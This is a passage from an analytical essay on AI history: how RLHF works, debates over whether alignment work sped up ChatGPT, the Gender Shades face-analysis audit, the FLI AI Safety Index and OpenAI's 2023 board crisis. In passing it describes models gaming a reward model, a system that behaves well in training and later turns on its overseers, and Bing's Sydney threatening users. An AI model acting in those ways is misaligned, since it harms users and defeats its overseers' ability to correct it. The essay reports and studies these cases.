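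RLHF proper starts with comparisons. The model wrote between four and nine responses to a prompt, and a labeller ranked them from best to worst. OpenAI's rankings covered about 33,000 prompts. Ranking uses a labeller's time efficiently, because putting nine responses in order gives 36 pairwise comparisons.

The next step is to train a reward model, a separate network that takes a prompt *x* and a response *y* and returns a score, *r*(*x*, *y*). For each pair, training adjusts the network to reduce

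−log σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

where y₁ is the response the labeller preferred, y₂ is the one she ranked lower, and σ turns the difference in scores into a probability. That probability is the network's estimate that a person would prefer y₁. If y₁ scores one point more than y₂, the estimate is 73%. If it scores three points more, the estimate is 95%.

Finally, the language model answers a fresh batch of prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes high-scoring answers more likely. Nobody has to read these answers, so a modest amount of human judgement can steer a lot of training. But the reward model is only an approximation of the labellers. A language model that optimises too hard against it will find answers that score well and that people would dislike. OpenAI therefore trained the model to maximise the score minus a penalty:

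r(x, y) − β log [ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ]

Here π is the probability the model now gives to the answer, and π₀ is the probability it gave after supervised fine-tuning. If training has made an answer 100 times more likely, the logarithm is about 4.6, and β sets how large the resulting penalty is. OpenAI also mixed in some of the original next-word training, because RLHF had made the model worse at some standard tests, including translation from French.

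The finished model reflects the preferences of particular people, mostly the labellers and OpenAI's researchers. The labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

### Why alignment researchers wanted it

Paul Christiano, who formerly led OpenAI's language-model alignment team (Filan, 2021), first wrote about the idea in 2015. Alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) explains that the simplest plausible approach to alignment is to have people judge a system's actions and train it towards the ones they rate highly. He expected simple versions to run into trouble because people can't easily judge the consequences of a complicated plan, and because a system might behave well in training and later turn on its overseers too fast for them to stop it.

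More ambitious proposals tried to extend human judgement to harder tasks. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. These proposals also require models to learn from human judgements, which are slow and expensive to collect. Before 2017, most of the machine-learning researchers Christiano spoke to thought this kind of training was impractical. He wanted RLHF to prove them wrong so that work on the more ambitious proposals could begin. *Open problems and fundamental limitations of RLHF*, a forum post on the method's weaknesses, quotes him calling RLHF a "basic solution".

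### From Atari games to chatbots

Christiano considered using feedback generated by a program, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that human feedback would be more convincing. In their first experiments, in 2017, they and their colleagues used people's choices between short clips to train software to play Atari games and move simulated robots. Christiano also tried the method on a language model that year, but the results were too poor to pursue. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI in mid-2017 and hoped to work on debate later, had more faith in using it on language. His team got RLHF working on language models in 2019, while colleagues were building GPT-2.

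At this point, the safety researchers' needs began to coincide with the company's goals. Weak models could hardly follow an instruction, so human feedback had little to improve. *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization* (Ngo, 2026) gives a history of what followed. Richard Ngo worked at DeepMind from 2018 and at OpenAI from 2021, so he knew many of the people involved. He quotes Irving's recollection, from Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine*, that after struggling for a while the researchers decided to "just make the language models stronger". Amodei told the journalist Karen Hao in 2019 that he wanted a model strong enough to have a meaningful conversation about human values. He led the push to scale up to GPT-2 and then GPT-3, with 10,000 NVIDIA V100 chips. As Ngo understands it, Irving supported this strategy and Christiano opposed it inside the company.

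GPT-3 came out in 2020 with 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021, and a team under Ryan Lowe put RLHF into production as InstructGPT. In the best-known result, labellers preferred answers from an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the full GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. Ouyang and colleagues report that when both models had 175 billion parameters, labellers chose InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% if GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. InstructGPT made things up about half as often in tasks such as summarising a text (21% against 41%), but it was no less biased. Several of these gains improve safety and also make a product that people will pay for.

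In 2021 John Schulman, who had been at OpenAI from the beginning, was working on WebGPT, which let a GPT model browse the internet. Some alignment researchers joined him because they thought a model that could look things up would be more honest. One commenter on Ngo's essay, who was on OpenAI's reinforcement learning team, recalls telling everyone involved that this was not a good reason. ChatGPT inherited much of WebGPT's code. A researcher from that period described it to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web", because ChatGPT kept the question-and-answer format and the RLHF but dropped the unreliable browsing.

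DeepMind developed a similar product through the same people. Its leaders expected general intelligence to come from agents that learn in simulated worlds and paid little attention to GPT-1 and GPT-2. Irving moved there from OpenAI and argued that text already contains what people have learned from the physical world. In 2020 he and Jack Rae started Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model, and he then led Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. Demis Hassabis later admitted that he had expected Sparrow to fail because the method "seemed too easy".

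Anthropic's first paper presented a general-purpose language assistant as a laboratory for alignment. Ngo points out that the company built an assistant so that it would have one to make helpful, honest and harmless, rather than fixing an existing one. Anthropic then trained assistants with RLHF, and later replaced much of the human feedback with AI feedback, a method it calls Constitutional AI.

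### Ngo's charge against alignment research

The alignment community planned to advance alignment faster than capabilities, or what AI systems can do. Ngo argues that the distinction between the two lost most of its meaning because almost any project could pass as alignment research. Supporters argued that larger models would give safety researchers something worth studying, that browsing would make models honest, and that language models were a safer route to general intelligence than DeepMind's agents. Each justification rested on a guess about what would have happened otherwise, and the people making the guesses stood to gain money, prestige and the approval of colleagues. Ngo calls this "pessimization", the tendency to produce the opposite of one's stated goals.

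Ngo singles out Christiano as the most influential. In Ngo's view, Christiano let his reputation for careful thought count in favour of OpenAI's strategy by working on the same projects as people with quite different motives and by not criticising the company in public. Ngo is as hard on himself, saying that he joined OpenAI largely for money, prestige and closeness to power, and that he once voted down a critical forum post, probably because he was scared of alienating the company.

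Ngo argues that people who keep achieving the reverse of what they intend should not have great power, and neither should communities that fail to hold them to account, though he does not say he is confident that speeding up AI was bad. Sincerity is central to this argument, but it is the part he has least evidence on. Christiano's conduct mostly fits his stated plan. He proposed the method years before anyone could sell it, and he left OpenAI for a small organisation doing theory. Ngo replies that the rewards of staying at such a company diminish after a few years anyway.

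Another commenter pointed out that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was far more pessimistic than Christiano, had warmly praised OpenAI's follow-up paper on training models to summarise text. He praised it because the researchers predicted that optimising too hard against human feedback would break down, and then measured where it did. Ngo conceded that this moved him some way from thinking the work had predictably gone wrong towards thinking it had been a reasonable bet.

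### What the release set off

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It was free and required no skill beyond typing. According to a Reuters report quoted in the comments on Christiano's post, the investment bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users in January 2023 and an average of 13 million visitors a day. UBS's analysts could not recall any consumer internet application growing faster in 20 years.

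Microsoft, which had already invested $1 billion in OpenAI, announced a further investment on 23 January 2023 that press reports put at $10 billion. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February. The next day Microsoft unveiled a version of its Bing search engine that used an OpenAI model. In April Google merged its Brain laboratory with DeepMind, and the combined group later built Gemini. Amazon and Google committed billions of dollars to Anthropic later in 2023.

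Google had the knowledge to move earlier. Its researchers had invented the transformer, the network design on which GPT is based. Hao reports in *Empire of AI* that after GPT-3 appeared, Jeff Dean, then head of Google Research, urged his division to pool its computers and train one giant model. Google's leaders did not take up the idea until ChatGPT frightened them into declaring a "code red". Meta's researchers had also asked for resources without success. GPT-3 and the InstructGPT paper were already public, but it took a rival's product with millions of users to change executives' minds. This is good evidence that releasing a product can prompt competitors to act when publishing research doesn't.

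### How much ChatGPT owed to RLHF

Christiano published his defence of RLHF on the forum LessWrong in January 2023, eight weeks after ChatGPT's release. He argued that the method mattered little to AI companies' profits, since imitating good examples worked nearly as well. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, replied that he was very confused by this. He wrote that RLHF was approximately the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT's effect was comparable to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities.

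Christiano answered that other differences mattered more. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to converse with ordinary users and had made it easy to access, and the public had not noticed how good language models already were. He thought supervised training on good dialogues would have had much the same effect.

Ngo takes the InstructGPT result as evidence against this. He quotes OpenAI's statement that labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter model to a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, and adds in brackets that the larger model had undergone supervised fine-tuning. That would mean a small model with RLHF beat a much larger one with only supervised fine-tuning, but the losing model was plain GPT-3. The confusion probably comes from a chart in which Ouyang and colleagues score every model by how often labellers preferred it to the supervised 175-billion-parameter model, which they chose as the baseline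 because its performance was near the middle of the range. The result therefore doesn't separate the effect of RLHF from that of supervised fine-tuning.

In a fairer comparison in the paper, InstructGPT's answers beat those of the supervised 175-billion-parameter model about 73% of the time. RLHF therefore improved the answers substantially, though by far less than a hundredfold difference in size suggests. Beth Barnes, an AI evaluator, told Ngo that the original result was probably partly due to training the model on the preferences of the people who then judged it. OpenAI tested for this with labellers who had produced no training data, and these labellers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate. However, they came from the same contracting firms, and Ngo accepts that the true advantage could be much smaller than the headline result.

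A second comparison comes from OpenAI's own products. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate answers that people had rated highly. It trained text-davinci-003, released a few days before ChatGPT, with a reward model and PPO. Christiano judged the difference between the two models real but modest. A commenter who had tried to hold conversations with 002 found ChatGPT clearly better on the day it was released. OpenAI may also have changed the training data, so neither impression shows the effect of RLHF alone. Training 002 also relied on human feedback, since people had chosen the answers it imitated, so the realistic alternative to RLHF in 2022 was a cruder use of the same ratings.

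Habryka later pointed to Bing's chatbot, which called itself Sydney and became notorious for threatening users and declaring love to them. He believed it had been trained for months with the next-best technique, and so showed that a chatbot without RLHF was commercially unviable. But another forum member had only guessed that Sydney had no RLHF, though Ngo repeats this as fact. Other commenters replied that Microsoft had simply trained Sydney badly, since it repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not.

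One of them suggested that RLHF does little to improve a model's good answers but a lot to prevent its bad ones. This explanation fits the evidence best. A large company deciding whether to release a chatbot worries mainly about the worst thing the chatbot might say, so RLHF may have mattered more to the decision to release than to how impressive the product was.

Habryka and Christiano disagreed less once they used numbers. Habryka guessed that worldwide investment in AI in 2023 was between $200 billion and $500 billion, so his $10 billion would be an increase of 2–5%. Christiano found that plausible, and estimated that powerful AI would arrive one to four weeks later if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, because he thought the new money was aimed more directly at general intelligence than most AI spending was, and because he feared a race between Google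 and Microsoft. He credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, which implies that RLHF accounted for at least four to eight weeks. Christiano estimated that his own work from 2017 to 2020, including work on early language models, had an effect of a few days.

These are guesses, as both men said. They also leave out who else would have developed RLHF. Christiano was sure that somebody would have, and named Schulman, who was focused on reinforcement learning and wanted to make useful things. Habryka answered that Schulman had safety motives too, and that an independent team would be better evidence. The two obvious candidates, Anthropic and the team behind Sparrow, were not independent, because Anthropic's researchers and Sparrow's leader, Irving, had come from OpenAI.

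If RLHF was bound to come, Christiano's work did little harm, but it may also have done little good. When a commenter raised this, he replied that doing things sooner and in a different way matters. That is fair, but it applies to the acceleration as well as to the safety benefits, so counting only one of them as counterfactual would bias the assessment.

### The chatbot that Anthropic held back

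Anthropic had a usable version of its chatbot, Claude, before ChatGPT came out, but did not release it because it feared speeding up the race. A commenter on Ngo's essay notes that Amodei has said this in an interview, but wishes someone with less of a stake would confirm it. Ngo, who is otherwise harshly critical of the company, gives it credit for the decision. Anthropic released Claude on 14 March 2023, three and a half months after ChatGPT.

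OpenAI's technology was replaceable in 2022, since Anthropic had an equivalent and DeepMind had Sparrow. Of the three companies, only OpenAI chose to release its system that year. It is unknown how long the others would have waited, but Google's record suggests that it was in no hurry.

OpenAI might also have caused the boom a little later with GPT-4. Christiano thought that the gap between what language models could do and what people believed they could do would have closed by GPT-4's release at the latest. GPT-4 came out 15 weeks after ChatGPT, on the same day as Claude. If it would have impressed the public as much as ChatGPT did, releasing ChatGPT brought the boom forward by at most 15 weeks. This makes the decision to release ChatGPT look less important, but it does not show that another company would have caused the boom in OpenAI's place, because GPT-4 was also OpenAI's model.

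Anthropic's restraint had little effect on timing, because OpenAI released its chatbot first, but it may have had a large effect on which company leads. The same commenter suspects that if Claude had come first, it would be the chatbot his grandmother uses, and Anthropic would have more influence over the public and politicians. He calls Anthropic's choice to hold back one of the most consequential in the history of AI safety. Another commenter wishes Anthropic had chosen differently.

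The episode also weakens the excuse that someone else would have done it anyway. Ngo does not recall how OpenAI's team justified the launch, but he expects that they reasoned this way. The others most likely to have done it were a small number of researchers at DeepMind and Anthropic who had the same worries, had often worked with one another, and could offer the same excuse. They might have agreed to wait, and Ngo calls it a colossal failure of coordination that they did not.

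### The overhang argument

Many people who feared AI still defended speeding up some part of it, because they thought progress now would prevent a sharper jump later. Landau-Taylor's critics made this argument when they said that a later start, with cheaper and more plentiful chips, would have led to a faster scale-up. The computing power that would build up unused in the meantime is called the overhang.

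Christiano applies this to RLHF, arguing that without it people would have underestimated AI for longer and then rushed to catch up. He would also rather transformative AI cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion, because a company that starts from low spending can increase it very quickly. His reasoning rests on the belief that most of the useful safety work will happen when researchers have systems that are close to dangerous and can watch them misbehave.

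A commenter defending the argument against Ngo explains that progress now makes each level of capability arrive sooner but slows the move from one level to the next, because developers have fewer and weaker chips at the earlier date. The argument is therefore not that progress now will delay dangerous AI.

An example with invented dates shows the tradeoff. If the boom begins in 2022 and dangerous systems take eight more years, they arrive in 2030. If it begins in 2026, when chips are better and cheaper, they might take five years and arrive in 2031. The early start brings dangerous systems one year sooner but gives researchers three more years with advanced systems, which looks like a good trade to someone who shares Christiano's view of safety work. But if the early boom itself pays for new chip factories, and dangerous systems therefore take only five years, they arrive in 2027. The early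 start then brings them four years sooner and gives researchers no extra time with advanced systems.

Ngo thinks the second case is closer to the truth. He cites a figure that AI investment made up 39% of US real GDP growth in the first nine months of 2025, and much of this kind of spending goes on data centres and chips. He also objects that people used the argument to justify speeding up every ingredient of AI progress. Some wanted faster algorithmic progress, others more investment or public awareness, and each assumed that something else would hold progress back, which would not be true if they all succeeded.

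Ngo's example of misuse is Sam Altman, who argued in 2022 or 2023 that faster progress on algorithms would reduce the danger of surplus computing power. Ngo later heard that Altman was planning to raise enormous sums for chip factories, which would add to the surplus. Ngo says he only then fully accepted that Altman had been lying about his motives.

Another objection is that AI systems might improve their own software without needing more chips, a prospect several people in AI safety now take seriously. If that happens, developing such systems early looks like a mistake. The argument's defenders reply that self-improvement would still be slower with less hardware. One commenter accepts this but finds the timing terrible, because self-improvement now seems likely to coincide with the steepest growth in chip spending.

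The argument holds up better over a year or two than over a decade. Chip factories take years to build, and one commenter thinks manufacturers are already at capacity regardless of investment. The supply of chips is therefore nearly fixed in the short term, and using it earlier may make progress smoother. Over a decade, supply grows to meet demand, which ChatGPT greatly increased.

### Whether critics should join the companies

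People worried about AI also disagree about whether to work for the companies that build it. Those in favour point out that somebody will be making the decisions inside those companies. One commenter on Ngo's essay argues that if everyone who feels afraid resigns, only people who aren't afraid will remain.

A former member of DeepMind's communications and policy staff gives some direct evidence of influence from within. In 2018 the company guided researchers to dismiss existential risk as science-fiction alarmism when asked about it. After months of internal campaigning, helped by the arrival of well-known safety researchers including Irving, DeepMind did less to discourage researchers from acknowledging the risk in public. This is one person's recollection, but it is specific about the rule, what changed, and who resisted the change (middle managers rather than the leadership). Insiders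 have sometimes held work back too. Ngo originally wrote that Amodei had been unwilling to delay even OpenAI's paper on scaling laws, which showed how predictably models improve with size, but he withdrew the claim after commenters told him that OpenAI had kept the paper back for about six months.

Sam Marks wrote the most substantial reply. He leads a team at Anthropic that works on supervising AI whose output people can't easily check. He said he would have made most of Christiano's choices, and that he ought to change course if those choices made things worse. But he wanted Ngo to count the benefits. In his view, systems as capable as today's could have been far more damaging and could have reasoned in ways nobody can read, and safety research deserves some of the credit for avoiding this. Ngo agrees that many things have gone better than expected, but attributes most of that to luck.

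One argument against alignment researchers joining AI companies is that they provide skilled labour. They were good engineers, and some of those at OpenAI spent their time on WebGPT. Another is that their presence gives the companies legitimacy. Marks, restating Ngo's view, imagines a recruiter telling candidates for other jobs at an AI company that they will indirectly support safety research such as his. Marks said this view made a lot of sense to him, although he prefers not to join public disputes over which groups deserve support.

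Working at a company may also change what people believe, or at least what they say. Ngo could find no public criticism of OpenAI by Christiano from his years there. He adds that no Anthropic employee has publicly resigned over the company's shift to building the most capable models. Their silence is hard to interpret because some of them may agree with the strategy. Irving, who left to join the UK's AI Security Institute, has been more open. He wrote that safety work inside the laboratories also speeds up AI, and that he thought the arguments for it were correct in many cases but "found them uneasy to live in day to day".

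Staying outside AI companies has disadvantages that are easy to miss. Jan Kulveit, who works with a research group in Prague, says that in early 2023 its members discussed how to improve language models by giving them space to reason and better tools for acting as agents. They published none of these ideas because they feared speeding up AI, and they returned to theory. The group then had trouble keeping staff and raising money. Kulveit observes that nobody gets credit for holding back, whereas Daniel Kokotajlo won a large audience for his warnings partly because he had worked at OpenAI. Critics who never joined an AI company are harder to find, so a list of influential critics will make joining look more useful than it is.

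In his career advice, Marks says that helping a favourite AI company move faster is very unlikely to be the best way to improve the world. He doesn't object to joining a company's safety team, and he also recommends independent evaluators such as METR and the UK's AI Security Institute. He thinks joining a company to gain political leverage over management is a weak plan, and he expects employees to lose influence quickly as AI does more of the research.

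## The Gender Shades audit of face-analysis products

Critics outside AI companies can test the companies' products and name the companies when they publish the results. The best-measured example is Gender Shades, an audit of software that predicts a person's gender from a photograph. Joy Buolamwini began it in 2016 as a master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and published it in 2018 with Timnit Gebru. Such software is far from transformative AI, but this case includes measurements from before and after the critics acted, unlike the cases of OpenAI's founding and ChatGPT's release.

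The audit was partly an insider's work, because Gebru worked at Microsoft Research at the time and Microsoft was one of the companies she and Buolamwini tested. It still counts as outside criticism because Buolamwini led it from a university.

### The benchmark and the error rates

App developers can pay a large company to analyze photographs of faces and return labels such as "female". In 2017, the standard collections of test photographs showed little about how well this worked for darker-skinned women. In IJB-A, a US government collection, 79.6% of the people had lighter skin and only 4.4% were darker-skinned women, so software could misjudge all of these women and still score above 95%.

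For *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) built a new benchmark, or fixed set of test cases, from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament. They chose countries with many women in parliament: Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa, where most people have dark skin, and Iceland, Finland and Sweden, where most have light skin. A dermatologist decided each face's skin type on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to judge the risk of skin cancer. The first three types counted as lighter and the other three as darker.

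"Gender Shades" tested three products in April and May 2017. It included Microsoft's and IBM's for the companies' market share and investment in AI, and Face++, from the Chinese company Megvii, to cover a developer from outside the West. The table shows how often each product got the gender wrong.

| Product | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
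|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

The products' overall accuracy ranged from 87.9% to 93.7%, which a company could have presented as good enough to sell. Darker-skinned women made up about a fifth of the benchmark but accounted for well over half of each product's errors.

Picture quality cannot explain most of the gap in error rates. The African portraits were generally of lower quality than the European ones, so Buolamwini and Gebru looked at South Africa alone, where the pictures were sharp and consistent and the members had a wide range of skin types. There Microsoft's software made no mistakes on men or on lighter-skinned women, but it misjudged 23.8% of darker-skinned women.

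### The retest

On 19 December 2017 the researchers sent their paper, with company names removed, to the three companies to give them time to respond. The New York Times reported the results on 9 February 2018, and Buolamwini presented them, with the companies named, at a conference two weeks later. IBM released a new version of its software 66 days after receiving the paper. Microsoft took 189 days and Face++ took 190.

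Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, reran the same benchmark in August 2018 and also tested Amazon and Kairos, a small face-recognition company, neither of which the original audit had named. These are the error rates for darker-skinned women.

| Company | Named in the audit | May 2017 | August 2018 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | −19.3 |
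| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | −30.4 |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | −17.7 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.50% | Unknown |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.37% | Unknown |

The benchmark contains about 270 darker-skinned women, so each misclassified face adds about 0.4 percentage points to the error rate for that group, and chance cannot explain differences this large. In 2018 the two unnamed companies' products performed much as the named companies' products had a year earlier. Both still classified every lighter-skinned man correctly.

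Nobody ran the benchmark on Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so the comparison has no baseline for them. Their products might have been far worse then and improved as fast as those of the three named companies, but that would be far-fetched. The named companies' error rates fell by 22.5 points on average, and Amazon and Kairos averaged 26.9% in 2018. To have improved as much, Amazon and Kairos would have had to start at about 49%, roughly the error rate of a coin toss. If they started at 30%, the named companies' average in 2017, ordinary progress accounts for about three points of the named companies' improvement, and something particular to those companies accounts for about 19.

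Something other than the audit may explain the difference between the companies named in Gender Shades and those that were not. Raji and Buolamwini did not pick the two unnamed companies at random. They chose Kairos because it had responded publicly to Gender Shades, and Amazon because of news that it was promoting face recognition to the police. These two companies may have had weaker teams or older software. But Amazon was at least as large as IBM and Microsoft, so a lack of money is a poor explanation for its result.

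The timing also raises doubt about whether the audit caused the improvements. The companies first saw the paper seven months after the first test, so it didn't prompt any fixes they made in between. IBM released its new version so soon after seeing the paper that some of the work was probably already under way. But IBM and Microsoft both referred to Gender Shades when they announced their updates, which is better evidence of cause than the dates are. There is no comparable evidence for Face++, which improved the most. Its new version appeared one day after Microsoft's, which might reflect competition or coincidence.

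The companies could also have tuned their software to the benchmark. The researchers did not give them the photographs, but the paper contained enough detail to reconstruct the set, and IBM made a replica. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%. IBM had counted only results with a confidence of at least 99%, so a developer who used every result would have seen far more errors than its figure suggested.

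Buolamwini co-wrote both the audit and the study of its effects, so an independent repeat would have been valuable. It would be difficult now, because European privacy law protects many of the photographs and the Algorithmic Justice League, the campaign group behind the project, therefore no longer distributes them. The group is releasing the original results from the three products instead, according to its *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*.

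Even with these doubts, the audit probably caused most of the improvement at Microsoft and a good part of it at IBM. It is harder to say how long the faults would have lasted without it. Researchers had reported in 2012 that face recognition used by US police was less accurate on women and Black people, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, found in 2015 that gender classifiers did worse on women. The products still had these faults in 2017, so publishing evidence of the general problem had evidently not been enough. In 2019 NIST tested 189 face-recognition algorithms and reported large racial differences. Gender Shades brought the repairs forward by about two years if that study would have happened anyway and had the same effect on companies, but its influence was larger if it helped to prompt the study.

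The NIST results also show that the repair was narrow. Many algorithms that check whether two photographs show the same person wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones. A wrong match is more likely than a wrong guess about gender to send the police to the wrong house. As part of the repair, IBM collected faces from the photo site Flickr to make its training data more diverse, without giving the people pictured an opportunity to consent.

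### Limits on sales to the police

In June 2020, during the protests over George Floyd's murder by a police officer, three of the companies went much further. IBM left the face-recognition market, Amazon paused police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to the police until Congress passed a law on the subject. Microsoft later announced that it would also retire gender classification and features meant to infer emotion and age.

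The Algorithmic Justice League lists these decisions among the project's effects, though it also mentions Floyd's murder and growing opposition to surveillance. The protests clearly determined the timing, since all three companies acted within the same month, two years after the audit. Amazon had responded to an earlier test of its software by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) by arguing that society shouldn't outlaw a technology because some people might abuse it. It kept selling to the police after Raji and Buolamwini named it in 2019, until the protests led it to pause.

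The audit may still have influenced what the companies chose to give up. By 2020 shareholders, civil rights groups and Kamala Harris, then a senator, had cited it in letters about face recognition, and San Francisco, Oakland and Somerville had restricted the technology. Limiting face recognition was therefore a well-known concession for a company that wanted to make one. In this way the audit contributed to the police limits, alongside the ACLU's campaign and the protests, but there is no good way to say how large its share was.

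Making face recognition more accurate is also a different aim from restraining its use. Greater accuracy should satisfy someone who objects to the software because it misidentifies Black people, but it gives someone who objects to mass surveillance more to fear. The audit gave companies a reason to improve the product, and a better product would normally be easier to sell to the police.

### Why naming the companies worked

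The fault was easy to measure. Non-experts could understand the gap between error rates of 34.7% and 0.3%, and a company could check the result itself. The researchers didn't need the companies' cooperation because they used the products as any paying developer would.

The flaws were also easy to fix. All three companies released better versions within about six months of seeing the paper, and IBM and Microsoft credited broader training data for much of their improvement. Overall error fell by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points, so no company had to give up sales or accept a worse product. The critics were in effect asking for a change that was already in the companies' commercial interest.

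Raji and Buolamwini think it mattered that the audit named several competitors at once. Once one of them fixed its software, the others would look worse by comparison. An audit that left the companies anonymous or covered only one would not create this pressure.

There is less evidence about the role of customers. Developers who built these tools into their own apps would have passed the errors on to their users, and IBM and Microsoft addressed those developers when announcing their changes. But no sales figures show that customers left or threatened to, so the companies may have been responding mainly to the press.

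### Grading frontier companies

The Future of Life Institute tries to put similar pressure on frontier companies by grading them. When it published its first AI Safety Index in December 2024, its president, Max Tegmark, told IEEE Spectrum that the purpose was "not to shame anybody", as quoted in the forum post *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. The summary of the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) states more frankly that the index uses "reputational pressure" to get companies to meet higher standards.

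The fourth and latest edition, from July 2026, covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, including testing for dangerous abilities, harms already caused, whistleblower protection and plans for controlling superhuman AI. The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June from public documents, news reports and a 35-question survey of the companies. Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew about, with no fixed weights for the indicators. The institute converted the letters to numbers (an A is 4.0 and an F is 0), averaged the grades within each area, and then averaged the six areas.

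In the first edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, Anthropic received a C and the other five companies got a D+ or lower, including Meta, which failed. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have been the top three since July 2025. The next table compares the December 2025 edition with the latest one.

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) |
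| OpenAI | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) |
| Z.ai | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D−) |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 (D−) | 0.87 (D−) |
| xAI | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) |
| Mistral | Not graded | 0.33 (F) |

Seven of the eight companies in both editions scored lower the second time, and their average fell from 1.56 to 1.39. The changes among the top scorers are too small to mean anything. OpenAI lost a letter grade over 0.03 points, and the report's text still gives it a C+. Between the two editions, two experts left the panel and one joined, and the institute added indicators for military use and serious incidents. Because the institute keeps individual grades confidential, outsiders can't tell how much of a change came from the companies and how much from the graders.

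The grades also depend more on the panel's views than an error rate would. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that several panel members are known for their concern about advanced AI, and reports Mistral's objection that the index penalises companies that let customers download and modify their models. A company can dispute the standard behind its grade, as Mistral did, but IBM could hardly dismiss misclassifying a third of darker-skinned women as a matter of opinion.

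Tegmark told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions", but the article gives no example. The best candidate for a documented example is the publication of whistleblower policies. The Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) reported that in July 2025 OpenAI's full policy was public, but only fragments of Anthropic's were. That December the index reported that Anthropic had shared more details and promised to publish its policy soon. Anthropic had published it by July 2026, when it and OpenAI were the only two of the nine companies with published policies.

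The order of events is consistent with the index having had an influence, but there were other pressures too. *Call on AI Companies*, an appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked for the same thing and cited the index. New state laws for frontier developers, including California's SB 53, were also arriving. The index probably deserves some credit because it asked for a specific document, named the companies that lacked one, and recorded Anthropic's promise.

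Meta is a second example. The December 2025 edition advised it to complete the survey, and it did so for the next edition, in which it was the only company whose score rose. But completing the survey is one of the 37 indicators, so a company can raise its grade a little just by responding. Overall participation stayed at five companies in the last two editions, because xAI stopped responding when Meta started.

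Companies have responded less well to more demanding requests. In December 2025 the index recommended that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind make the danger thresholds in their safety policies measurable, and in July 2026 it had to repeat the recommendation to all three. Meanwhile, those three and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause if their models became too dangerous, in some cases making a pause depend on what competitors did. A company can publish a whistleblower policy with little risk to its business, but if it pauses alone, it may lose its position to a rival. Competition, which encouraged Microsoft and IBM to repair their software, discourages companies from keeping their promises in this case.

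Some customers also push against safeguards. The Future of Life Institute reports that the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's model, and that Anthropic lost the contract because it refused over autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. There is no comparable report of a large customer leaving a company over a poor grade.

The index also depends on the companies for much of its evidence. Buolamwini and Gebru could test a product whether or not its maker approved, but the institute cannot inspect a company's security or unreleased models, and it has to assume that official reports are true. Still, its survey brings out facts that would otherwise stay private. OpenAI, for instance, disclosed that its own staff had been using the model widely for some time before outside testers finished their work.

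The index has no clean control group because it grades nearly every leading developer. Mistral comes closest, since it joined only in July 2026 and, like Amazon and Kairos, has no earlier score. It came last and had no published safety framework. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai had none either, though the index had graded all three before. Z.ai has been in every edition, originally as Zhipu AI.

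## The 2023 dismissal of OpenAI's chief executive, and studies of firms that lose a leader

Unlike auditors and campaigners, who can embarrass a company, its directors can dismiss its chief executive. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, and he returned five days later. The dismissal tested how much power legal control of a frontier company gives a board in practice. It is weak evidence of how much Altman himself mattered, because he was gone so briefly. Economists have better evidence of how much individuals matter, from studies of what happened after founders, heads of government and leading scientists died.

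### Five days in November

A charity controlled OpenAI. In announcing the dismissal, OpenAI (2023) called the charity's board the "overall governing body" for all OpenAI activities. Altman owned no shares, so the directors needed only a majority of their own votes to remove him. Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Board Forces Out Sam Altman, for Cause* (2023) contrasts his position with that of Mark Zuckerberg, whom Meta cannot dismiss because he controls the company.

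The directors said their review had found that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", as TheWrap's *OpenAI Leadership Shakeup as President Quits After CEO Sam Altman’s Removal* reported. They gave no examples. They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Greg Brockman, the company's president, resigned the same day, and three more people followed, including the director of research, Jakub Pachocki, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023).

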